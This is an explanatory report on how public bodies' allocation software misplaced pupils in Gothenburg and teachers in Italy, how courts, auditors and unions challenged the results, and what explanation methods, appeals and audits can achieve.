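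In an invented example, Elsa lives on the south bank of a river, 900 meters from North School in a straight line, but the walk over the nearest bridge is 6 kilometers. South School, also on the south bank, is 1.2 kilometers away in a straight line and 1.4 on foot. Suppose the program first considers each child for the nearest school, and a school with too few places takes the children who live closest. North School has one place left. Elsa gets it because Nils, who lives on the north bank, is 1 kilometer away, 100 meters farther than she is. Nils goes to Hill School and takes the last place there, which would otherwise have gone to Omar, who lives farther away.

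| Child | School by straight line | Walk | School by walking route | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa | North | 6 km | South | 1.4 km |
| Nils | Hill | 2 km | North | 1 km |
| Omar | Forest | 5 km | Hill | 2.3 km |

The program got only one child's distance badly wrong, but all three children have a longer walk. Omar's parents would have particular trouble finding out why. They could check his and Nils's distances to Hill School, and both would be correct. The error is in the placement of a girl they have never heard of, at a school they did not apply to.

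The program may have considered more than straight-line distance. In an essay for FEPS (2025), Kronblad describes it as optimizing placements on that distance alone, but she inferred this from the results. The city auditors later came to a milder conclusion, that it took too little account of parents' wishes. The auditors' conclusion seems safer to rely on because 78% of pupils got their first choice, although many of them may have chosen the nearest school.

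### Corrections that displaced nobody

The city apologized in May 2020 and began offering new places to children whose schools were too far away. It reviewed every such placement in a grade, whether or not the family had appealed, so that the offers would not benefit only parents who knew how to complain. Families could accept the offer or keep the place they had, and the city promised that no other child would lose a place.

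That promise protected children who were happy with their schools, but it limited what the city could correct. In the example, Elsa would get an offer because her walk exceeds the limit for her age. If she and Nils are in grade 4, his 2-kilometer walk is well within the limit, so he would get no offer, even though he lost his place at North School because of the error.

Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* (2020) reports about 500 of these corrective decisions. Families could also request a transfer. By July the city had considered about 2,100 requests, some made for unrelated reasons. It offered places in about 500 cases and refused the other 1,600, many because the requested schools were full.

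Kronblad estimates that about 700 children had to spend all of lower secondary school, normally three years, at the wrong school. The Stockholm School of Economics' seminar announcement *Tech seminar* (2022) says that the system originally misplaced more than 1,000. The two figures are compatible if most of the 500 corrections went to misplaced children. Neither can be exact, because many different sets of placements would have been lawful, and a child could have had a place at a given school in some but not others.

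An outside review, summarized in Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on caseworkers during the correction process. The reviewers' spot checks found no pupil who had gained a place through this pressure. But instructions changed during the work, so staff did not treat all cases alike. Some pupils may also have benefited when individual schools added places. Staff had no case-management system, which created a risk that they changed decisions without good reason.

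### The auditors' findings

The city's auditors reported in March 2021, nearly a year after the placements. They found serious shortcomings in the handling of the school choice and gave the school board the more severe of their two grades of formal criticism (Göteborgs Stad, *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad*, 2021). They still recommended discharging the board from liability for 2020.

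According to Kronblad's chapter, the school authority had ignored warnings about the straight-line distances from headteachers and the software's developers. The system had the wrong address for some schools. Rules required staff to refer any decision against the parents' wishes to a supervisor, but they had not done so. The official who formally made the decisions had never seen them. The authority had also kept the politicians on the school board poorly informed.

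Staff had made only a few spot checks before publishing the results. The authority feared that administrators who reviewed the placements might be tempted to change individual ones. The pressure on caseworkers a few weeks later suggests this fear was reasonable. But staff could have looked for errors without changing anyone's place. They could have listed all the children whose walking route exceeded the city's own limit, and the list would have contained hundreds of names.

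Kronblad and her colleagues Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring studied the case and coined the term "organizational ignoring" for the way public institutions keep themselves and others from seeing a system's faults. *Justice blind to algorithms?*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, describes their argument that this can make even a simple program impossible to scrutinize. The term fits the school authority, which had warnings and chose not to look. It fits the courts less well, since they may have understood the problem and still thought the law required proof from Kronblad.

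In April 2026 Kronblad told her story in The Guardian under the headline "I took an algorithm to court in Sweden. The algorithm won." The Adam Smith Institute replied in *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI* that the local authority was at fault for leaving out the river. Kronblad would agree with much of this, since she stresses in her chapter that the program was easy to understand and involved no AI, and that the city's conduct made it inaccessible.

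### The lawsuit

In May 2020 Kronblad asked the Gothenburg Administrative Court for a legality review, in which a court can annul a municipal decision but cannot replace it. She wanted the court to declare the code unlawful, not to move her son. Such a ruling would invalidate the whole process and force the city to place everyone again.

She argued that the program had ignored parents' wishes and used the wrong distances, and that errors in some children's placements had caused errors in others'. She also argued that the program had made the decisions by itself, a practice Swedish law did not allow in municipalities until July 2022. To prove this, she emailed the city about 20 times asking for the algorithm. The city neither sent it nor issued a formal refusal that she could appeal. She instead collected the placements and inferred the program's rules from them.

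The city replied, without offering evidence, that the program had only supported decisions by its staff and that the city had done its best to respect parents' wishes. The court ruled that because the two sides disagreed about the facts, Kronblad had to prove that software, not municipal officials, had made the decisions. Her analysis of the results was not enough. The judges did not ask the city for the program, although Italian courts had demanded access to a program in a dispute over teaching posts.

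The court of appeal declined to hear the case. Kronblad then turned to the Supreme Administrative Court, and the auditors published their report while she was waiting. She submitted it as new evidence, but the court gave no reasons for refusing her leave to appeal, and no court ever examined the program.

Kronblad treats the missing code as the decisive gap in her evidence, but she also needed the records of who had approved each placement, which the city held along with the code. Although the code could have shown that the program used straight lines, it could not have shown whether an official reviewed the results before the city published them.

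### Who should have to prove it

The court's position is more defensible than Kronblad allows. Any resident of a Swedish municipality can request a legality review, even of a decision that does not affect them. If an unsupported allegation were enough to shift the burden of proof, one resident could make a city defend thousands of placements every year. The remedy she wanted, annulling the whole process, would also have taken places away from the large majority of families who had got a school they asked for, and the court had no power to draw up a better plan.

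Swedish municipalities have made a similar argument about single placements. In a Lund case decided by the Supreme Administrative Court (HFD, 2015), their national association objected that annulling one child's placement affects the rights of others, and that a municipality should not have to move one pupil to make room for another. In 2020 a government inquiry proposed abolishing appeals against school placements, according to the Gothenburg administrative court's comments on the proposal, *Remissyttrande över betänkandet En mer likvärdig skola* (Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, 2020).

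These reasons justify limiting the remedy better than they justify leaving the burden of proof where it was. Kronblad proposes reversing the burden in cases about algorithms, so that whoever uses a system must show that it is lawful. She also wants courts to be able to review the code. The city could have met such a burden far more easily than she could, by producing the program and its approval records.

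Existing law may already have allowed the court to do this. In *Mål nr 3393-24* (2024), the same court, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, explained that the complainant must normally prove a decision unlawful, but that the burden can shift to the municipality, which must be able to show what it based the decision on. The court cited a precedent from 2010, ten years before Kronblad sued. Shifting the burden only after a complainant had produced some real evidence would also address the worry about bare allegations. Kronblad's analysis of the placements would probably have been enough, since the auditors later confirmed its main points.

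### Why 875 appeals could not fix it

About 875 families appealed their own placements. The Lund case shows how such an appeal can succeed. A boy lived 2.2 kilometers from the school his parents wanted and 3.2 from the one he got. The city had filled the first school with the children living nearest to it. His parents submitted a list of some of those children, with their distances to both schools, and the city did not dispute it. For some of them, switching schools would have increased the distance only from 650 to 900 meters. The parents won in September 2015, two years after the boy was due to start. The ruling established that living nearest to a school does not by itself give a child priority.

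His parents could point to particular children who needed the place less. Omar's parents in Gothenburg could not, because the child who took his place really did live closer. They would have needed data on everyone to find the error. Kronblad and other parents started to gather this data by comparing their results, which took time, contacts and technical skill.

Even if every family in Omar's position had won, the court could only have annulled their refusals one at a time. The program's other placements would have stood, including the one that started the chain. To repair the fault, the city needed to correct the distances and rerun the program for everyone, ideally before announcing any results.

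### Stockholm's published rule

Stockholm measures what a child would lose by going elsewhere, much as the Lund parents did. The City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement* calls this relative proximity. For a child who applies to the nearest school, it is

distance to the next closest school − distance to the school applied for

and the child with the highest value gets the place. The city works through an example with two children, Lucas and Alice, who both apply to their nearest school. Lucas lives 700 meters from it and 850 from his alternative, so his value is 150. Alice lives 500 meters from it and 600 from hers, so her value is 100. Lucas gets the place although Alice lives closer, because he would have to walk farther than she would to any other school.

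If a child applies to a school that is not the nearest, the city subtracts the distance to that school from the distance to the nearest one, which gives a negative number. Elsa's value for North School would be 1,400 − 6,000 = −4,600, which would put her near the bottom of the list. Stockholm measures along walking and cycling paths and states that it does not use straight-line distance. It also gives some siblings priority and breaks ties at random.

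Parents can use a map to work out their child's value and challenge the city if its figure is different. They still can't tell whether the value is high enough unless they know the lowest one that won a place. A published rule doesn't guarantee that the software follows it, either. Gothenburg had also published its distance limits, and said it measured them along walking routes, in the year its program used straight-line distances instead.

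### New rules in Gothenburg

In August 2020 the city announced an action plan (Göteborgs Stad, *Skolval 2020*, 2020). The city moved responsibility for school choice to another department and promised better planning of places, more say for the politicians on the school board, and rules that followed the Education Act more clearly. By 2024 the city gave priority first to children with an older sibling at the school, then by relative proximity, absolute proximity, and finally lottery. The distance limit for the oldest pupils had fallen from 8 kilometers to 6.

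The city had also added a safeguard against long journeys. Children with no more than one school within the limit got a "guarantee place" at a school near home, ahead of everyone else. This was a sensible response to what had happened in 2020, but the city had not put it in its admission rules. Two families, each with an older child at the school they wanted, challenged the city's March 2024 placements in court. The city had admitted four pupils through guarantee places in one case and 21 in the other, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg's *Mål nr 3602-24* (2024).

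Both families won in June 2024. The city told the court how it had ranked the children, and the judges could compare this with the published rules, so the families did not need the program. The court annulled the two placements but had no power to give either child a place at the school.

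## Italy: teachers posted by algorithm

Charlotta Kronblad lost her case in Gothenburg because she could not prove what the city's program had done. An Italian teachers' union in a similar position won access to the education ministry's source code, the written text of its program. Italy's highest administrative court later ruled that the ministry had acted unlawfully by assigning posts using a method nobody could follow. A similar dispute still arose over the software that assigns substitute teachers, and the country's highest civil court did not settle it until 2026.

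### Sent hundreds of kilometers away

In 2015 a school reform set up a national plan to hire teachers permanently. Candidates ranked all of Italy's provinces, and the law required the ministry to work through each person's list in order. Phase B of the plan filled existing vacancies. A few weeks later, Phase C filled extra posts for additional teaching and for covering short absences.

The Council of State (Consiglio di Stato, 2019), Italy's highest administrative court, heard a case about upper secondary teachers from Puglia who were hired in phase B. The ministry had sent them to lower secondary schools in distant provinces, to teach subjects they had never taught. In phase C, teachers who ranked below them got jobs in their chosen subject and home province. The order of the phases could produce this result by itself, because the higher-ranked teachers went first, when fewer posts were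 open, and were off the list by the time the local posts appeared.

In 2016 the ministry ran a special transfer procedure called mobility. According to an order by the Tribunale di Napoli (2017), teachers hired in phases B and C from the old ranked lists were to get their permanent posts through this procedure, which covered vacancies nationwide. Teachers ranked their preferences, and the software was meant to assign each person a post based on these preferences, their scores and the vacancies. Many were sent to provinces far from home, although there were free posts in provinces they had ranked higher.

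### How a lower score can win

In *When Geography Shapes Preferences*, Cavallo and Doğan, two economists at the University of Bristol, study the regular transfer procedure, for which about 100,000 tenured teachers apply each year. Teachers can list single schools or whole municipalities, districts and provinces. Scores reflect seniority, family circumstances and qualifications, and teachers already working in an area have priority there.

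The program uses a version of deferred acceptance, a standard matching method. Each teacher applies to the first item on their list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections. If a teacher lists a whole town, the program tries the town's schools one by one in a published order.

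The national agreement with the unions adds an exception for cases where a teacher who asked for a whole area competes for a school with a teacher who named that school. If the area still has another free post, the teacher who named the school gets the post there, "albeit with a lower score."

Suppose a town has two schools, Dante and Verdi, with one free post each. Galilei, a school elsewhere, also has one.

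| Teacher | Score | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | Any school in the town | No transfer |
| Bruno | 40 | Dante | Dante |
| Carla | 80 | Galilei, then Verdi | Verdi |
| Dario | 95 | Galilei | Galilei |

Anna and Bruno first compete for Dante. Anna's score is higher, but Verdi is still free, so the program gives Dante to Bruno and sends Anna on to Verdi. Meanwhile, Carla loses Galilei to Dario and applies to Verdi, where she beats Anna. The program has rejected Anna at both schools and does not revisit those decisions, so she stays in her old post. If she had asked for Dante by name, she would have got it.

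The exception is sensible in that, without Carla, it would have let both Anna and Bruno move, whereas going strictly by score would have left Verdi empty and Bruno where he was. Cavallo and Doğan propose a method that keeps this advantage but revises earlier choices, so once Carla took Verdi, Anna would get Dante and Bruno would lose it. In a test on data for preschool teachers, the new method gave 3.87% of them a better result than deferred acceptance without the exception.

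The 2016 procedure had special rules, so this exception may not have caused its worst results, but it may explain why there were complaints every year. In September 2016 the education minister, Stefania Giannini, told parliament that about 3,000 teachers, or 2.4% of applicants, were going to court. She said that 1,000 to 1,200 had done so in a typical earlier year, and that she suspected a structural problem.

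Teachers could find this exception without seeing the code, because it was in a published agreement. One teacher who wanted to return to Catania had heard that a precise request improved the odds, and asked on a forum which schools there had vacancies. The ministry also publishes the scores of the teachers assigned to each school, so Anna could see that Bruno had only 40 points.

### The union gets the code

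The union Gilda asked the ministry for the 2016 algorithm. That September, officials gave the union a memorandum in which the contractor, HPE Services, described the program in ordinary Italian with some examples. They refused to provide the source code, arguing that it was not an administrative document and that copyright protected it. Gilda's lawyer objected that the description left out some conditions in the transfer agreement.

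In March 2017 the regional administrative court in Rome ruled for the union (TAR Lazio, 2017). It reasoned that the software alone determined where each teacher went, so the code was part of the administrative procedure and the people affected had a right to see it. Copyright might prevent the union from exploiting the code commercially, but not from copying it to defend its members.

The court accepted that the memorandum made the program understandable to ordinary citizens. But it was an interested party's account, and the union needed the code to look for programming errors. In Gothenburg, for example, a plain-language description based on the city's published rule would not have revealed the straight-line error.

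Gilda commissioned four engineers to examine the code. According to Molise Tabloid, which carried the union's account, they found the developers had written the first stage in COBOL, an old programming language, and the other three in C. They found the code confusing and needlessly long, with some lines missing. The ministry had also left out files that the program referred to and documents describing its database. The engineers could not tell whether the ministry or the contractor had prepared the input data, and concluded that a complete check was impossible.

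The union said this left little doubt that the algorithm was to blame for the wrong postings, but the findings do not prove it. Long and confusing code is more likely to contain errors, but in its account the union did not identify an instruction that sent anyone to the wrong province. The court had given the union the right to the code, but to reproduce a single posting, the engineers would also have needed a working program, the vacancies, and the scores and preferences of everyone who competed for the same posts.

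TAR Lazio continued to grant access, recognizing a right to the source code of software used in a written examination for school principals (*Sì al diritto di accesso all'algoritmo di calcolo del software*, 2019).

### Two judgments in 2019

The Puglia teachers lost in the lower court in 2016, but in August 2017 the Council of State ordered the ministry to look again for local posts that suited their experience and rank, without relying on the software. The ministry did so, and by the 2018–19 school year all the teachers were working in upper secondary schools. The order concerned available posts, so it did not require the ministry to remove anyone else.

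The final judgment, number 2270 of April 8, 2019, confirmed these posts. The Consiglio di Stato approved of automating large, routine procedures based on objective data, even with no human involved in individual decisions. But it regarded the algorithm as an administrative rule written by people, and held that they had to exercise any discretion when they designed it. The rule had to give a definite answer for every case, however unlikely.

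The judges drew two requirements from this. First, the rule must be knowable, with an explanation that citizens and judges can read of who wrote it, how it sets priorities and which data it uses. Second, a court must be able to review all of it, from the data to whether the rule is reasonable. The judges held that the ministry's failure to meet the first requirement was enough to invalidate the procedure. They also found the results irrational, because teachers with less experience had received posts that more experienced teachers had requested.

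The next month, in a case about the 2016 transfers, the lower court stressed that a decision without reasons undermines the right to a defense (TAR Lazio, *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606*, 2019). Neither the teacher nor the judge can follow how the ministry reached such a decision.

The Council of State returned to the 2016 transfers in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). The teachers had been hired in phase C and won in the lower court, partly because the ministry had left the whole procedure to an unknown algorithm. The Council of State dismissed the ministry's appeal but changed the reasoning. It accepted automation even for discretionary decisions and saw no need to apply every traditional procedural rule to it.

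Instead it set out three principles, drawing on the EU's data protection regulation. People have a right to know when an automated decision concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The process must include a person who can check the result and confirm or reject it. The result must not discriminate, which may mean correcting the program's input data.

The ministry had argued that the algorithm simply translated its instructions into mathematics. The judges replied that the ministry had to prove this and explain how the program worked. In the Puglia case the teachers had shown particular breaches of the law, but here the lack of transparency was enough on its own. Kronblad would have benefited from this rule, because the city would have had to show how its program placed children. The judges also held that suppliers could not rely on confidentiality, because companies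 that provide such tools to public authorities accept the need for transparency.

The teachers kept their victory, and some had already received the transfers they wanted. The judges also upheld a separate finding of unequal treatment. Special-needs teachers had to stay in that type of post for five years, and the ministry had made no exception to let them take part in the special transfers.

It is not clear how the human check would work. Giannini's figures imply about 125,000 applicants in 2016, and reviewing each posting for five minutes would take more than 10,000 hours. An official who looked only at Anna's file would find two rejections that followed the rules. It would be more useful for officials to review every case in which someone lost a requested school to a teacher with lower priority. A program could list these cases in moments, but a person would still have to decide which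 were justified.

### Winning without the code

Disputes over transfers of public employees normally belong to the ordinary labor courts, as TAR Lazio acknowledged in 2017. It could hear Gilda's case because that was about access to documents. The Council of State could rule on the Puglia postings because the ministry had not contested jurisdiction on appeal. A teacher might therefore have to go to an administrative court to obtain the code and then to a labor court to obtain a post.

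Labor courts could decide individual cases on much simpler evidence, and teachers could win without proof of an error in the code. In December 2023, more than seven years after the transfers, La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023) published a ruling upholding a teacher's claim over the 2016 procedure. She had documented her application, score and posting, and the ministry did not dispute them. The Puglia teachers had also got their new posts while the algorithm was still unknown to the court.

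Disclosure still had some value, because it let outside experts see how poorly the ministry had documented its program. The 2019 judgments helped teachers more, because they required the ministry to justify its results even if nobody could find the faulty line of code.

### Passed over in one round, excluded from the next

About one in five of Italy's 907,929 teachers had a short-term contract in 2020–21, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy's school system*. In 2020 the ministry introduced provincial rankings for substitutes, known as GPS, and a computerized procedure. Under the 2020 rules, teachers still accepted posts in person, through a representative or by agreeing online in advance, according to the Corte di Cassazione (2026), Italy's highest civil court. The 2022 rules fully automated the assignment of annual posts.

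Under the 2022 rules, teachers list the schools they would accept, and the software fills vacancies in several rounds. It can include posts that become free as late as December 31, so teachers have to choose without knowing where all the vacancies will be.

Suppose Elena ranks tenth and lists only schools in her home town. When the software reaches her, the only free posts are in another town, so she gets nothing. A week later a teacher gives up a post at a school on Elena's list. The software continues down the ranking and gives the post to someone in fortieth place, without going back to Elena. She has never refused an offer, but the software treats her as if she had withdrawn for the year.

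Under the earlier rules, a post that became free later went to people who had not yet had an offer, and only those who had turned one down lost their chance. The 2022 system treated teachers who left a school off their list as if they had refused a job.

AlgorithmWatch describes this as a fault in the program, which fails to reset the list of candidates before filling the next vacancy. Gilda again asked for the software, but the ministry did not deliver a part essential for the analysis, and the union went back to TAR Lazio. Examining the code could hardly settle this dispute, however, because the ministry agreed that the software skipped people like Elena and said the rules required it.

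### An error or the lawful rule?

The disagreement concerned two passages in the 2022 ministerial order. Under the first, teachers who leave out a school give up only the preferences they did not express. Under the second, teachers who cannot be placed for this reason receive no post from that ranking "for the school year." The ministry interpreted the second passage as excluding them from all later rounds. The teachers' lawyers could reply that their clients had not given up the schools they listed.

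Courts in Turin and Catanzaro found the procedure unlawful. Courts in Venice, Asti, Messina and Rome accepted it as a reasonable way to keep appointments moving. The Naples court of appeal accepted the order itself but found that the ministry had misread it by treating the omission of a school as the refusal of a job. Judges disagreed even within Rome. A protest text, Informazione Scuola's *Algoritmo secondo turno Ulteriore vergogna* (2024), quotes a Rome labor court that awarded a passed-over teacher the post and damages, although the city's court of appeal accepted the ministry's rule that year.

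A case from the province of Chieti settled the question. A teacher got no post for 2022–23, although posts at schools she had listed became available in the second round and went to people with lower scores. The court in Vasto ruled for her, but the school year was over, so it awarded compensation based on the points she would have earned from the job. The ministry appealed. In October 2025 the appeal court in L'Aquila, which leaned towards the ministry's view, asked the Court of Cassation for a ruling.

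Serra (2026), in *Sulle conseguenze della mancata indicazione dell'aspirante alla supplenza*, sets out the ministry's defense that if passed-over teachers could return in later rounds, each appointment would lead to another and schools could not start the year. This is a good argument against letting teachers who already have a post move to a better one, because each move opens a new vacancy. It is much weaker in Elena's case, because she has no annual post to leave, so giving her the free one would normally end the chain of appointments.

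On June 5, 2026, the Court of Cassation rejected the ministry's interpretation. It held that teachers give up only the schools they leave out and remain eligible, in order of rank, for listed schools that become free later. The judges found it reasonable that Elena cannot complain when a lower-ranked teacher gets a school she left out. But they held that excluding her from schools she did request had no secure basis in the text, went further than an orderly procedure required, and violated the constitutional principle of appointment by merit.

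### A new rule for 2026

By then the ministry had changed the rule for future appointments. In December 2025 its advisory council on schools, CSPI (2025), welcomed a draft that would let teachers who got no post in one round take part in later ones. UIL Scuola's *Graduatorie provinciali per le supplenze 2026/2028* (2026), a union guide, explains that when a post becomes free, the software now goes through the ranking again instead of continuing from the last person appointed.

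The 2019 principles did not prevent the dispute, because they mainly concern whether people can understand and check an automated decision. Teachers understood why the substitute software passed them over, but they needed a court to decide whether the rule was lawful. For several years, the answer depended on which court heard the case.

Older claims still depend on individual lawsuits. Altarimini's *Supplenze scuola, il Tribunale di Rimini boccia l'algoritmo Gps* (2026) reported, a day before the Cassation ruling, that a teacher in Rimini had won recognition of his right to an annual post, along with the missing points and damages. La Tecnica della Scuola's *Perde la cattedra a causa dell'algoritmo e va a lavorare al supermercato* reports that a teacher who lost a post and went to work in a supermarket was awarded €24,000.

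Losing a post can also hurt a teacher in later rankings, because teaching experience earns points. The L'Aquila court noted that ministerial orders after 2022 had repeated the same mechanism, so teachers passed over in those years may have similar claims. The American transplant network made hospitals find the patients whom its old kidney formula had delayed, so patients did not have to sue. The Italian ministry could try to find the affected teachers from its records of rankings, preferences and appointments. It would have to recalculate each round, since giving Elena a post in one year would have changed which posts were left for everyone ranked below her.

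## What explanation, appeal and audit achieved across the cases

Parents in Boston got the new school times withdrawn in about two weeks, while at least one Italian teacher waited more than seven years for a ruling on her transfer.

| Case | Who objected | What they saw | Who could change the result | Who audited | Time to correction | Past harm repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston start times | Parents, councilors, civil rights groups | General goals, then each school's time after the vote | Superintendent and school committee | Nobody outside | About two weeks | Plan never took effect |
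| Louisville buses | Principals, bus staff, parents | Routes, weeks before school opened | District leaders and board | Consultants, then the state auditor | Some lost service returned after about a year | Partly |
| Dutch train crews | Crews and their unions | Cost and variety of each proposal | Management, with the works council | Nobody outside, but consultants ran tests for the works council | 18 months | No, new rules covered later shifts only |
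| London ambulances | Crews, callers | Almost nothing | Managers | Outside inquiry | Under two days to abandon the system, years to replace it | No |
| US kidneys | Patients, doctors | Simulated results of each option | Transplant network | Scientific Registry | 11 years for the ranking rules, 23 for the race adjustment | Partly, through waiting-time credit |
| UK livers | Patients, charities, doctors | List of variables, and scores on an outside website | NHS Blood and Transplant | Its own committee, outside researchers | Over four years for a change on cancer, age still unresolved after the 2025 review | No |
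| Gothenburg schools | Parents | Their own child's place | School authority | City auditors, outside reviewers | Months, for about 500 pupils | Partly |
| Italian teachers | Teachers and unions | A description, then incomplete code | Ministry and courts | Engineers hired by a union | Three years to more than seven | Mainly for those who sued |

Boston and London made the quickest corrections, both by abandoning the new system and returning to older methods. The Dutch railway took 18 months to agree on a better plan, and the American kidney network took 11 years. Only the kidney network and Gothenburg's school authority looked for people they had harmed instead of waiting for individual complaints.

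### What people could do with an explanation

People can't ask for an explanation of software they don't know about. Galetta and Pinotti (2023), in *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration*, estimate that Italian public bodies mostly do not tell the people concerned that they use automation. Parents in Gothenburg had to work out from the results that software had been used.

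Boston and Louisville announced the aims of their plans, so people could support later starts for teenagers but could not see what their own families would give up in return. A goal without that information can look like a pretext. In a statement published by the Boston Teachers Union, the Boston Education Justice Alliance accused the district of using equity and cost savings as "excuses". According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), Michelle Wu's city council office did something more useful by compiling a spreadsheet of the change at each school. The district could have published the same spreadsheet before the vote.

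Sébastien Martin, one of the designers of the Boston plan, told Education Week (2019) that the algorithm could not make a political decision and was "only able to show many trade-offs." The district saw those trade-offs, but families mostly did not. The Dutch works council benefited most from seeing the trade-offs, because it could ask for another run and then choose a different plan. In the American kidney debate, the simulations at least let patients see how each option would affect their age group.

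A published rule with worked examples lets people show that a public body has broken it. Parents in Stockholm can check the city's figure for their child's relative proximity, though not the child's place in the order. The city also states what families who don't apply can expect. For the youngest children, this is a school with free places within about two kilometers on foot, a distance parents can check with a map.

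Source code was less useful than people often assume. Galetta and Pinotti classify the Italian teacher software as an expert system, a set of if-then rules fixed in advance, which should be among the easiest kinds of program to check. The union's engineers still could not reproduce a posting because they lacked the data on everyone who had competed for it.

The web calculator for British liver scores helped one patient, Sarah Meredith, more than any of these did, because she could test her own record. A calculator works for a liver score because the score depends on one patient's record and one donor. In a bus plan, changing one child's address can alter the best routes for everyone, so a calculator would have to solve the whole problem again.

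### Asking what would have to change

Researchers have started to work out how to explain plans made of whole-number decisions, such as whether to open a depot. In the method described in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025), the person asking names a property that the plan should have had. The method then looks for the smallest change in the planner's figures that would make a plan with that property optimal.

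Their smallest example has three unnamed items. Suppose these are possible ambulance stations. Station A costs £1 million a year and can handle 1 call an hour, B costs £2 million and can handle 3, and C costs £2 million and can handle 2. The county needs to handle at least 3 calls an hour as cheaply as possible, so the program minimizes

A + 2B + 2C, where A + 3B + 2C ≥ 3

and each letter is 1 if the station opens and 0 if it does not. The solver opens B alone, for £2 million. People who live near C want to know why they have no station.

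An analyst can first require the plan to include C. The cheapest such plan opens A and C for £3 million, so C would cost the county an extra £1 million. The analyst then changes the capacities of B and C, starting with the smallest changes, and each time compares the cheapest plan with C to the cheapest plan without it.

| Capacity of B | Capacity of C | Cheapest plan with C | Cheapest plan without C | Result for C |
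|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | A and C, £3m | B, £2m | Loses |
| 3 | 3 | C, £2m | B, £2m | Ties |
| 2 | 2 | A and C, £3m | A and B, £3m | Ties |
| 2 | 3 | C, £2m | A and B, £3m | Wins |
| 1 | 2 | A and C, £3m | None possible | Wins |

A change of one call an hour only makes a plan with C tie for best, so the solver may still pick a plan without it. Engelhardt and colleagues call this a weak counterfactual explanation. A strong one puts C in every best plan, which here takes a total change of two calls. An official who told residents "had C been able to handle 3 calls, it would have opened" would be claiming too much.

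Residents can use the answer to work out which figures are worth disputing. If they know that C has room for another ambulance, they may have found a data error. But if everyone accepts the capacities, their objection is to the county's decision to choose the cheapest plan.

Larger problems are much harder. Engelhardt and colleagues found the smallest change in problems of up to 40 items within a few hours, whereas Netherlands Railways had about 14,000 trips to cover on a weekday. They also proved that even deciding whether such an explanation exists is almost certainly a harder kind of problem than finding the plan. Problems that allow fractional answers are easier, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) describes one type of counterfactual for them that takes about as long to compute as the original solution. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations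 in Integer Optimization* (2026) offers a fast approximate method for whole-number problems. It also notes that planners can model the same situation in different ways and get different optimal plans. A counterfactual is therefore only as reliable as the model used to compute it. In Louisville, one that assumed 30 seconds per stop would have misled families if buses really took 60.

For many complaints, the analyst's first step, which is the test that Demeulemeester and colleagues propose, may be enough.

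### Explaining schedules to the people who make them

Someone who questions a work schedule often has a particular swap in mind, which is easier to check than the whole schedule. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (2018) describes a method that tests whether every job has exactly one worker, whether moving or swapping jobs would let the busiest worker finish sooner, and whether the schedule respects fixed decisions, such as a nurse who cannot do a certain job. The method can then state in plain language which of these tests the schedule fails.

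*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) added travel, skills and equipment, and tested a tool with 28 employees of Terranova, an Italian utility software company. The employees repaired faulty schedules, answering half the questions by hand and half with the tool. They got 54% right by hand and 74% with the tool, and their median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71.

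These are large gains, but the tool's own checks determined which schedules counted as correct. On some questions, people working by hand found better solutions than the tool first suggested. In the hardest question, a job needed two pieces of equipment that different workers had. The tool's suggestions looped, and only 29% of respondents gave a correct schedule.

*Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (2022) looks at how to explain a schedule to staff whose preferences it does not meet. In one of its studies, ten managers and assistants who had used a scheduling tool at the bank J.P. Morgan gave very different justifications for the same scenarios. If experienced users disagree this much about what counts as a good explanation, a single standard format may not satisfy everyone.

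These ten people and Terranova's employees worked on making or repairing schedules. Faster repairs help them, but don't show that a worker with an unwanted shift would understand the explanation or could use it to get a different shift.

Some true explanations also leave people with nothing to correct. When several plans tie, nothing about the losing person explains the result. In other cases the explanation is that someone else needed the place more, which the person can check only with facts about a stranger. The Lund parents in Sweden could list other children's distances to two schools, but a liver patient cannot read another patient's blood tests. An auditor could confirm the comparison without revealing who the other patient was. After that, the first patient could dispute only how the system defines need.

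### Which challenges fit which faults

The cases support using collective appeals for disputes about goals and weights, but only partly support using individual appeals for wrong data.

Individual correction works when the error is in one person's record. A liver patient's doctors can send in new test results, and a Louisville family got its bus stop moved back within a day, though only after a television station took up the complaint. Gothenburg's straight-line distances were also wrong, but 875 appeals could not fix the problem because each appeal dealt with only one family's placement. Each wrong placement could displace other children, so the errors spread across the city. Craig Merritt noticed the race adjustment on his kidney reports, but the remedy came only when the network made hospitals recalculate the results of every Black patient on their lists. When an error affects many records,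 the public body has to correct them all and run the allocation again.

Individual appeals are poorly suited to disputes about goals and weights. The Henderson parents in Boston wanted a later start for one school, which would have affected other schools' buses. Sarah Meredith's doctors had no way to override her score. UNOS's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* describes a way to do this for American liver patients. If a patient's score does not reflect how urgently they need a transplant, the hospital can ask a review board for an exception and appeal if the board refuses. This can correct the formula's effect on one patient without changing the formula. But each exception moves that patient ahead of others who may have a similar case, so the board needs consistent guidance. If it keeps granting exceptions for the same condition, the formula probably needs changing.

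Unrealistic planning parameters are hard for the public to challenge. Parents in Louisville did not know how many seconds the planners had allowed for each bus stop, and would have had trouble showing that the figure was wrong. Drivers and route coordinators could have judged it, but the district kept their department out of the planning. Challenges to such parameters need to come from staff before the plan takes effect.

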